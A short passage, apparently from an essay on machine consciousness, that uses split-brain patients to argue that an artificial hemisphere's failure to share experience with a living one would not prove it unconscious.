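If the person saw only half the scene, that would not prove the artificial hemisphere was unconscious either. The connection might be too poor, or the artificial hemisphere might have an experience that the living one could not share. After surgeons cut the corpus callosum in some people with epilepsy, the speaking hemisphere often can't report what the other has seen. Yet the other hemisphere is also living tissue, and it can point to the right object with the hand it controls.
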